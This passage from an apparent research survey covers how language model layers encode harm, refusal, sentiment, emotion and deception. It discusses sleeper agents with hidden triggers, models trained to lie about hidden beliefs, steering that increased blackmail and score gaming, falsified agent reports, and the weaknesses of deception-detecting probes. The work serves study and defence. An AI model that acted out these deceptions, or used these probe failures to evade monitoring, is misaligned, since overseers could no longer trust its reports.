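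To check whether these layers were needed to recognise harm, the researchers trained a separate probe at each layer on the last token of the prompt. At layer 16, before any skipping could occur, the probe had an AUROC of 0.946 on held-out prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report when layer 21 ran and wrote it when that layer was skipped. In another, running layer 20 turned a harmful answer into a refusal. The layer-16 probe had strongly classified both requests as harmful.

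Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer changed six refusals into harmful answers, about 3%, and left 170 unchanged. It changed only one harmful answer into a refusal. For most requests, no single layer in the second half was decisive, perhaps because several contribute to the same decision. FlexiDepth always runs its first 16 layers, so the experiment could not test whether any of those layers is decisive.

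A further experiment suggests that a tendency to refuse exists by layer 16. The researchers took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its last token's activation at that layer with one from a request about exploiting such flaws. The reply began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials", but then explained how to make repairs. A random replacement of the same size produced no such opening. This is only one example, but the replacement evidently transferred the tendency to refuse without changing the subject of the reply.

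### Individual neurons

The layer-removal experiments in the previous section pointed to the early layers, in one case with a peak at layer 2 of 32. Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and Jun Sun, who ran those experiments, have since found a very different distribution across layers using another method. In *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), they searched for "safety neurons", single values inside the feed-forward parts that are higher for harmful requests.

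They compared neuron activity at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. They selected neurons that were significantly more active on the harmful requests, after correcting for the number of comparisons, and discarded any that were active on ordinary test questions. They ranked the rest by AUROC and kept about 2,500.

Hardly any of these neurons were in the early layers. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 layers, their numbers rose steeply between layers 8 and 14 and peaked at layers 12 to 16. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, most were in layers 15 to 21.

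This is consistent with the high accuracy of early probes. A probe can combine thousands of weak signals, while the ranking scores each neuron on its own. Suppose an early layer has 100 independent neurons, and for each one the averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by 0.3 standard deviations. Each neuron alone has an AUROC of only 0.58 and would rank poorly. If a probe sums their activations, the difference grows to 3 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to 0.98. The early layers may therefore hold plenty of information about harm, spread across many neurons.

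Zhao and colleagues selected the 2,500 neurons for distinguishing harmful requests, not for causing refusal. To test the neurons' effect, they fixed each neuron at its average value for harmful requests, whatever the input. The average success rate of four jailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 33.1% to 0.3%, but the model also refused 31.3% of ordinary questions, up from none.

The neurons can trigger refusals. But the intervention fixed all of them at once, including the few outside the layers where most of them are found, so it cannot show that those layers contribute most to the effect.

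### Weights that carry refusal

Base models already separate harmful from harmless requests, so comparing an aligned model with its unaligned counterpart can show where training added refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into an otherwise similar model and counted how many refusals this added.

Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which both have 28 layers, and 100 harmful prompts that the first model refused and the second answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights from the first model into the second produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying the feed-forward weights also produced 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts.

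The researchers then copied feed-forward weights four layers at a time. The block at layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) produced the most refusals, 13. Layers 20 to 23 produced 11, and layers 4 to 7 produced 8. To test combinations, the researchers started with the best block and at each step added the one that gave the most refusals. Refusals rose to 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 when they added the seventh.

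Zong and colleagues repeated this search on three smaller sets of prompts, both for this model pair and for a second pair built on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The block of layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches. The Llama results are weaker evidence than this agreement suggests, because no single block produced more than two refusals out of 30, and on one set of prompts no block produced any. The researchers broke such ties by counting other safe answers.

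Copying half the network at a time gives different results, because attention and feed-forward weights are then copied together. In the 28-layer pair, copying the second half produced 44 refusals and copying the first half produced 24. In the Llama pair, on one set of 30 prompts, copying the first half produced 18 refusals and copying the second half produced none. The weights that matter are therefore spread well beyond one block, and their distribution depends on the pair.

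Zong and colleagues describe layers 8 to 11 as mid-network. Counting from 1, these are the ninth to twelfth layers, so the block crosses the boundary between the first and middle thirds in both architectures. This result supports a role for early layers in refusal more than any other here, although the block alone could transfer only a small share of the refusal.

### Different refusals at different depths

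Chat models decline requests for several reasons, but all of these studies treat refusal as one behaviour. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared requests for dangerous content with requests about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. They used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 42-layer Google model.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to find the 250 features most specific to each of two types of request: requests for dangerous content and questions about the model itself. Deleting the features for dangerous content reduced refusals of dangerous requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused all the questions about itself. Deleting the features for self-reference reduced refusals of questions about itself from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of the dangerous requests.

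The researchers also activated the dangerous-content features while the model answered 50 harmless questions, and it refused eight of them. In one case, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish and called language learning "potentially dangerous". Activating random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. Features linked to harm can therefore cause refusal even when the request is harmless. But some of the 250 features probably represent refusal rather than harm, because the researchers selected them only for being more active on dangerous requests, which the model refuses.

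To compare depths, Khindkar and Povarova deleted features at three layers and had another model rate how fully Gemma complied, from 0 to 5. The table shows the average change in that rating.

| Layer (of 42) | Dangerous content | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

The features for dangerous content had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear one at layer 20. They must therefore start to affect refusal somewhere between the two, but the experiment doesn't show where. The self-reference features appear to act from layer 9, but the evidence is weak. There were only 10 to 20 prompts of each type, and at layer 20 the 95% confidence interval for the self-reference effect ran from −0.15 to +0.55, so the true effect there could be zero. Also, many of the refusals lost on self-reference prompts were replaced by evasive replies rather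 than real answers.

### Why the layers differ

The table gives layer numbers as published, some of them counted from 0.

| Study | Model | Method | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models | Direction that best controls refusal | 21 of 80 to 62 of 80 | 26–78% |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmfulness and refusal directions most alike | About 12 of 32 | 38% |
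| | | Directions furthest apart | 20–28 of 32 | 63–88% |
| Li and Harris | FlexiDepth (Llama-3-8B) | Probe for harm | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| | | One layer reverses the refusal | 20 or 21 of 32 | 63–66% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Most safety neurons | 12–16 of 32 | 38–50% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Most safety neurons | 15–21 of 28 | 54–75% |
| Zong and colleagues | 28-layer Qwen pair | Most effective block of copied weights | 8–11 of 28 | 29–39% |
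| | 32-layer Llama pair | Most effective block of copied weights | 8–11 of 32 | 25–34% |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Gemma-2-9B | Deleting self-reference features | 9 of 42 | 21% |
| | | Deleting dangerous-content features | 20 of 42 | 48% |

Differences between models cannot explain the whole spread. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same architecture, yet their results range from layer 8 to layer 28. The results do follow a plausible order, though, and each method may be detecting a different stage of the same process. Weights at layers 8 to 11 help start the process, and the neurons that respond most selectively to harm are most common at layers 12 to 16. Around layers 20 and 21, a single layer can still occasionally change the outcome. In later layers, the refusal signal is largely independent of the harmfulness signal.

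Differences in method don't explain all of the variation either, because Arditi and colleagues applied one procedure to all 13 models and still got depths from 26% to 78%. Part of that range may come from expressing depth as a percentage. The best direction came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2 7B, so it was earlier in the larger model as a percentage but came after more layers. If forming a refusal takes a certain number of layers, that number will be a smaller percentage of a deeper network. Qwen 72B does not fit this explanation, since it also has 80 layers and its best direction came from layer 62.

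## In which layers do sentiment and emotion appear?

Sentiment, the positive or negative attitude of a text, is a simpler feature than harmfulness or refusal. Single words such as "wonderful" convey much of it, but context can reverse it, so sentiment is a good test of which layers respond to words alone and which use context.

In the review "The food was not good, but I loved the evening," the word "good" is positive, the phrase "not good" is negative, and the review as a whole is positive. A model can represent the sentiment of the word before layer 1, in the token's starting vector. Representing the sentiment of the phrase takes at least one layer, because attention has to bring information about "not" to "good". The sentiment of the whole review should appear later, because the model has to weigh the two phrases against each other, and only a token near the end can draw on both.

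### A single direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. They put positive and negative adjectives into a template for one-line film reviews and recorded the activation at the adjective. Thirty adjectives of each kind were enough to find a direction, which the researchers computed in five ways, including difference-in-means and a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so the methods were probably estimating the same direction.

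To test whether models use this direction, the researchers patched only the part of an activation that lies along it. In Pythia-1.4b (24 layers), patching a single layer reversed the model's classification of every template review. It also reversed 53.5% of classifications on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of real film reviews with human labels, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The 53.5% result used a direction optimised to change the output, while the difference-in-means direction reversed only 17.4%.

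On real reviews, patching worked best near the middle of the model. If the direction reflected only the words, patching would more likely have worked best at the first or last layer.

A single direction captures only part of how a model represents sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of the same events, in different tones and for different audiences. They found a shared sentiment direction in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, but it accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared distance between a positive text and its negative counterpart. Part of the rest varied with tone and audience.

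### Negation as a test of context

In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" is negative but the sentence is encouraging. Tigges and colleagues tracked 27 such negated words through GPT-2 small. Between layers 1 and 10, the score along the sentiment direction changed sign for 78% to 100% of them, depending on how they computed the direction. The scores for words such as "fail" and "doubt" turned positive after a few layers.

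Some of the components involved in this are in early layers. One neuron in layer 3 (the fourth layer, since numbering starts at 0) responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation. Its response depends partly on an attention head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" back to "not".

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, reached a different conclusion about the same model. Hatua patched activations between paired sentences and measured the effect with a sentiment probe on the final layer. Swapping a sentiment word for its opposite had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, and the rest of the sentence made little difference there. A second test used 8,000 pairs that covered negation, sarcasm and other kinds of context. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect and layers 0 to 3 for 15%, so Hatua concluded that the model takes context into account late.

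But some pairs in the second test only replaced a word such as "wonderful" with "horrible", without changing the context, and these also had their largest effect in layer 11. This is probably because patching layer 11 replaces nearly everything that a probe on the final layer can read. The sign changes are better evidence, and they suggest that GPT-2 small begins to handle simple negation within its first few layers.

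### Sentiment stored at punctuation and names

A comma has no sentiment of its own. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless found that models store sentiment there. They gave Pythia-2.8b (32 layers) short stories in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". It does so in several steps:

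1. Attention copies information from "John hates parties" to the comma that follows.
2. At the second "John" and at "feels", attention heads read that comma and store the result.
3. At the final word, "very", heads read "John" and "feels", and the model predicts "nervous".

The heads the group identified for the last two steps are in layers 12 to 22. GPT-2 small works similarly in a template review that ends "This movie is". Heads in layer 7 of 12 write the reviewer's opinion to the noun "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there.

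To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers swapped activations between stories with opposite preferences, holding the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not shift its attention to other tokens. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 38% when they swapped the words but not the commas, and by 37% when they swapped only the commas.

Distance made the summaries more important. In a version with full stops instead of commas, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, that ratio rose to 1.15.

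The same happens in real reviews. The test used Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the margin above chance. Replacing the commas' entire activations with an average lowered it by 19 points, so most of what the model used from the commas lay along this one direction.

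A middle layer can therefore hold a summary of a clause's sentiment at a token that has no sentiment of its own. A probe can find the summary at that token only after attention has moved the information there. The same is true of harm at the template markers of a chat prompt.

### Reading one token or all of them

The choice of tokens affects layer-by-layer results for larger models too. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the last token with probes on a combination of all tokens. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) used the last token at five depths. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) averaged over all tokens.

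| Study | Model | Classes | Tokens | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 2 sentiments | All | 3 | 96.1% |
| | | | Last | 14 | 95.3% |
| | | 6 emotions | All | 0 | 86.9% |
| | | | Last | 4 | 68.9% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 7, including neutral | Last | 14 | 77.6% |
| | Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 7, including neutral | Last | 27 | 79.8% |
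| Bollepally and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 10 emotions | All | 11 | 63.6% |

With all tokens available, emotion was easiest to read in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The texts in the emotion dataset are short, and many of them probably contain a word for the emotion. For sentiment with all tokens available, layer 14 scored within 0.1 points of layer 3, so which layer scored best means little.

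Bollepally and colleagues used descriptions of situations, many of which name no emotion, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball." A classifier given only the count of each word reached 54.6% accuracy. The model's activations at layer 11 added nine points, and accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17. This gain, which measures how much the model contributes beyond vocabulary, is largest around the start of the middle third of the layers.

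*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) also questions early peaks in probe performance. Probes for some components of emotion did best in very early layers but performed poorly when applied to later ones. The paper suggests that these probes had picked up superficial cues such as sentence length. That may be right, but a probe could also fail on later layers because the model represents the same feature along a different direction there.

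### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded its activations on 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions. To get a difference-in-means vector for each emotion, they took the mean activation over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Hollowell (2026) describes this method and repeats much of it on another model in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

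The main measurements came from about two thirds of the way through the network. The resulting vectors differed most along a dimension that had a 0.81 correlation with human ratings of valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is. This pattern was stable across the middle and late layers. Steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and increased how often it used blackmail or gamed the scoring of a task.

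Hollowell used the base model Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, before any layer had run, and reached 0.72 at layer 31. The correlation with arousal (how intense or agitated an emotion is) rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Words alone evidently carry much of the information about valence but little about arousal. The arrangement of the vectors settled between layers 22 and 26, where the logit lens also began to return recognisable words.

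At layer 31, the vectors no longer just detected emotion words. When a document contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector's activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. The model may be storing information at these tokens, as it does at commas, although Hollowell treats this result as a possible flaw in judging vectors by their peaks.

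The depth differed between two smaller models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found that the correlation with valence in Gemma-4-E4B peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which stories they used. With one set of stories, it had fallen almost to zero by layer 18. In Apertus-8B, the correlation stayed near zero until about layer 17 of 32 and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21.

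These correlations show in which layers valence is the largest difference between emotions, but valence may also be readable in other layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation fell sharply while the overall arrangement of the vectors hardly changed, so the vectors probably still contained information about valence. The valence direction also shifted between layers in both models, which could explain why a probe trained on an early layer fails in a later one.

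Later layers may also represent the emotion of the coming reply instead of the user's. For example, the words "sorry" and "glad" that Zhou and colleagues decoded at layers 16 to 24 of Llama-2-7b-chat belong to the reply. The reply's emotion often differs from the user's. Bollepally and colleagues found that replies matched the user's emotion only about half as closely as the user's own message did, and the gap was widest for anger. Yet Zhang and Zhong could still detect the user's emotion in the activations hundreds of tokens into a reply.

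It is less clear how far models rely on such vectors when they judge sentiment. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed eight emotion directions at layer 14 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and layer 18 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. A probe given only a tweet's scores along these directions classified its sentiment with about 90% accuracy. Deleting the directions lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by more than nine points, but it also changed the activations far more than deleting random directions did. When the changes were equal in size, deleting the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more in the two models than deleting random ones. On film reviews, the difference was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues deleted the directions at a single layer, so later layers may have rebuilt the sentiment from what remained.

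### When emotional wording triggers a refusal

Emotion can also interfere with the refusal signal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put first-person statements of feeling in front of requests and left the requests unchanged. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B.

To find where this happens, the group trained a probe at every layer to predict refusal from the last token before the reply. The probes did best at layer 22 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 36 in Qwen, both about 69% of the way through. At these layers, emotional wording moved harmless requests along the refusal direction but did not consistently shift harmful ones.

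EmoRSS subtracts this shift while the model runs. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features closest to the refusal direction, then averaged how much emotional wording changed them. Subtracting this average change lowered refusals by only 2.6 percentage points in Llama and 4.9 in Qwen. Subtracting 20 times as much in Llama and 10 times as much in Qwen lowered refusals to 7.3% in both. Llama's refusal rate without emotional wording was 17.2%, so the larger subtraction must also suppress refusals unrelated to emotion. Llama still answered none of the harmful requests, while Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 2.1%.

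The choice of layer mattered, especially in Qwen. The same intervention left refusals at 7.8% in Llama and 13.0% in Qwen when applied one layer away, and at 16.2% and 24.5% when applied at the final layer. Miao and colleagues did not report this comparison for early layers, so emotion and refusal may begin to interact well before layer 22.

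## In which layers does deception appear?

Deception is a hard test for the claim that safety features appear early, because no word marks a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to believe that every user is female and to hide this belief. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used feminine forms, and its written reasoning stated that the user was female. When a user asked directly about their gender, the model replied, "I don't have any information about your gender." That reply would be true from most models, and it is a lie here only because of what this model believes.

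A layer that represents nothing but words should therefore miss lies, unless something else in the text gives them away. Often something does, such as an instruction to lie. Studies of deception also measure four different things:

- false statements, which the model reads but did not make itself
- lies that the model tells because the prompt instructs it to
- strategic deception, where a scenario gives the model a reason to deceive but no instruction
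- hidden triggers, cues that make a model misbehave because someone trained it to respond to them

### True and false statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) examined how Llama-2 models represent simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China."

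Patching showed that the activations at the end of a statement, including at the full stop, affected whether the model called the statement true. The researchers studied the full stop's activation at layer 15 of Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers. They also plotted activations from many layers along the two directions in which the activations varied most. True and false statements were mixed in the early layers and separated quickly in what the paper calls the early-middle layers. Statements that joined two claims with "and" separated later.

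The plots also suggest why negation can mislead a probe. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements was the reverse of the direction for negated ones. The two were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. A probe trained on plain statements at such a layer could score very well on them and still get negated statements backwards.

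To test whether the model uses the truth direction, the pair shifted activations along it. With a difference-in-means direction computed from plain and negated statements, the shift moved the model's output for false statements 85% of the way to its usual output for true ones, and its output for true statements 97% of the way to its usual output for false ones. With a direction from a logistic regression probe trained on the same data, the figures were only 33% and 52%, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well.

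Like the cosine similarities discussed earlier, these plots could miss a small difference in the early layers. A model also isn't lying when it represents someone else's sentence as false.

### Lying on instruction

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek had trained two of the models to reason. The researchers trained a probe on the last token at every layer. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through and then declined slightly. The peak was around 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models and 90% in the 7B reasoning model. In the 1.5B models, the probes did little better than guessing.

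*Rift* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the same models. Its data were honest and lying answers about 12 facts in each of three subjects. A probe trained on geography and tested on science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer and scored lowest at the last. But *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the prompts, which differed between honest answers and lies. Testing on a new subject does not rule this out, because the prompts there differ in the same way.

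One study found almost no sign of deception in this model, while the other found it throughout. The difference probably comes from the data. In *Rift*, a probe can succeed by detecting that the prompt asks for a lie, and a model can represent that request as soon as attention has moved information from a word or two.

Preparing the lie itself seems to take longer. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) to tell a lie about the capital of Australia and, using the logit lens, found that the false answer partly formed in intermediate layers, at the template tokens just before the reply. The prompt contained the word "lie" from the start.

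### Deception without an instruction

A deployed model that deceives its users will usually do so without being told to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research built the best-known probe for such cases. They trained it on the activations of a model instructed to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on scenarios in which the model deceived without instruction, such as one about insider trading. They reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false positive rate of 1%.

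Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the described method first averages the scores over each response. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2%.

The probe reads a fairly early layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) followed the original selection procedure for Llama 3.3 70B and arrived at layer 22 of 80 (counting from 0), which is 29% of the way through the network.

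Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two situations directly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which also has 80 layers. Every prompt contained a scenario and a true fact. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive. Probes worked best at layer 35, or 44% of the way through, but the choice of token mattered enormously:

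| Training data | Test data | AUROC at layer 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, reply | Instructed, reply | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, reply | Instructed, reply | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous, reply | Spontaneous, reply | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, reply | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.604 |

Before the reply began, even a probe on the best layer at the last prompt token could barely predict whether the model would deceive without being told to. Whether it deceives may be determined only as it writes the reply, whereas everything that makes a request harmful is already in the prompt. Detecting deception therefore depends on the token position as well as the layer.

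The high scores on replies also call for caution. The prompt states the true fact, so a probe could detect deception from whether the reply agrees with the prompt, without detecting any intent to deceive.

Luikham found that the best steering vectors came from the last prompt token, even though probes detected little there. In a small sample of fabricated replies, subtracting the spontaneous direction from that token at layers 19 to 32 turned 86% into honest ones, compared with 35% for random directions.

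Results are mixed for deception by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of Gemini, Google's model, through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on layer 27 of its 47 layers. The probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Because the probe used GLM's activations to judge Gemini's behaviour, it could only have detected signs of deception in the record that GLM's activations represented, not Gemini's beliefs.

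The more optimistic *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes are effective at detecting sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. These probes read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through each model, leaving out nearly all of the first third.

### Hidden triggers

A sleeper agent is a model that misbehaves when it encounters a hidden trigger. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes how to detect sleeper agents that Anthropic researchers built from Claude 2 and similar models. One wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

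The probe was built from only two short texts. Both asked, "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" while the other answered "yes". Subtracting the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, at the final token in a middle layer, gave a direction. This direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written any code. The probe did not separate these prompts in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

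The separation between the two groups, measured as the distance between them relative to the spread within each, was negligible in early layers. For coding prompts, it peaked about 45% of the way through the model and then faded towards the last layer. Questions unrelated to coding, which never triggered the behaviour, hardly separated by year. The middle layers therefore seem to represent whether the model will misbehave rather than just the year in the prompt. A probe might still detect the difference in an earlier layer.

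The signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. The researchers suggest that the training which inserted the trigger may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model which became deceptive another way might not have it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether such a model deceives at all. It may have learned a reflex, much as a dog learns to whine at the door to be let into the garden. They call an act strategic deception only if it is chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs, like a bluff in poker. To tell the two apart, they would change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. A detector that works on one may fail on the other.

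They raise two more doubts about the examples researchers use. A model placed in a fictional scenario may be playing a part without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Von Klinski and colleagues used role-play to test probes from earlier studies. They asked three models factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. Each model answered correctly as a helpful assistant, but falsely when a system prompt made it play one of 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The group counts this as lying because the false answer contradicts the model's default answer. Smith and colleagues might not call it lying, but a detector meant to catch falsehoods should still react to it.

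Most probes separated the true and false answers well. But a detector that read only the system prompt would have scored perfectly, since every false answer came with a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt and tested the probes again. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with layers counted from 0:

| What the probe was trained on | Layer (of 80) | Different prompts | Same prompt |
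|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 20 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 21 | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| The answer to "Did you lie?" | 31 | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 34 | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe) | 32 | 0.549 | 0.325 |
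| The group's own training set | 20 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The two older probes that held up best were trained on true and false replies to the same kind of prompt. For the probes whose scores collapsed, the training prompt or the question had often revealed the label. One exception was a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, which still scored 0.824.

A further test suggests that many of the probes had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. The system prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the user asked for 7 + 6. Each probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, meaning they usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The exception did badly on other tests.

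The group's own probe scored 1.000 here. The researchers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the probe's training set included questions where the model had been told to give the wrong answer, so answering truthfully always meant disobeying. The probe's score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, since the training set contained no characters.

Probes can also flag text in which nobody is lying. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on misaligned models, tested the Goldowsky-Dill probes on honest texts with features typical of deception. The probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation as deceptive.

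Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, including the one that hid its belief about gender, and checked that each model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. Half marks would be chance in these median scores, which average the accuracy on lies and on honest answers:

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
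|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of this drop comes from badly placed thresholds. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold separated them barely better than chance. It also did poorly when the model was prompted rather than trained to hide a belief about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe did well in that case, which suggests that training made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

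Cooney and colleagues compared these detectors with another language model that read only the transcript, including the written reasoning but not the system prompt. It scored 0.82 on the trained models, better than any of the probes. But the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning exposed, which gave the model reading the transcript an advantage. Boxo and colleagues also compared their probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which read only the arguments. They describe the probes as competitive with these models, particularly when the probes were used in larger models. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a later lie-detection competition, Aletheia's Quest, with separate tracks for detectors with and without access to activations.

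The training prompts affect all of these results more than the layer does. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved the average AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline. Using the test results to choose the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

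### Is deception readable as early as harm?

Von Klinski and colleagues give the clearest example of a misleading early layer. For each probe, they normally chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data from the same source as the training data. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, this was layer 4 of 80. Each training pair for that probe contains the same true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Only the instruction differs, and a probe can evidently detect that difference by layer 4.

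At that layer, the probe scored only 0.645 on role-play with different prompts, and between 0.47 and 0.56 on the four tests where the prompt did not give away the answer. Another probe, based on the question "Are you being deceptive?", would have used layer 5, where it did no better than chance on most tests. The researchers used layers 22 and 36 for the two probes instead.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on simple fabrications and tested them on four kinds of lie, reading Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth (about layers 8 and 26 of 40). For comparison, they trained another probe on half of each test set, using the model's response to a question about whether it had been deceptive. The table shows AUROCs.

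| Lie | Simple fabrications, 20% depth | Simple fabrications, 66% depth | Same kind of lie, 20% depth | Same kind of lie, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About being human or an AI, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
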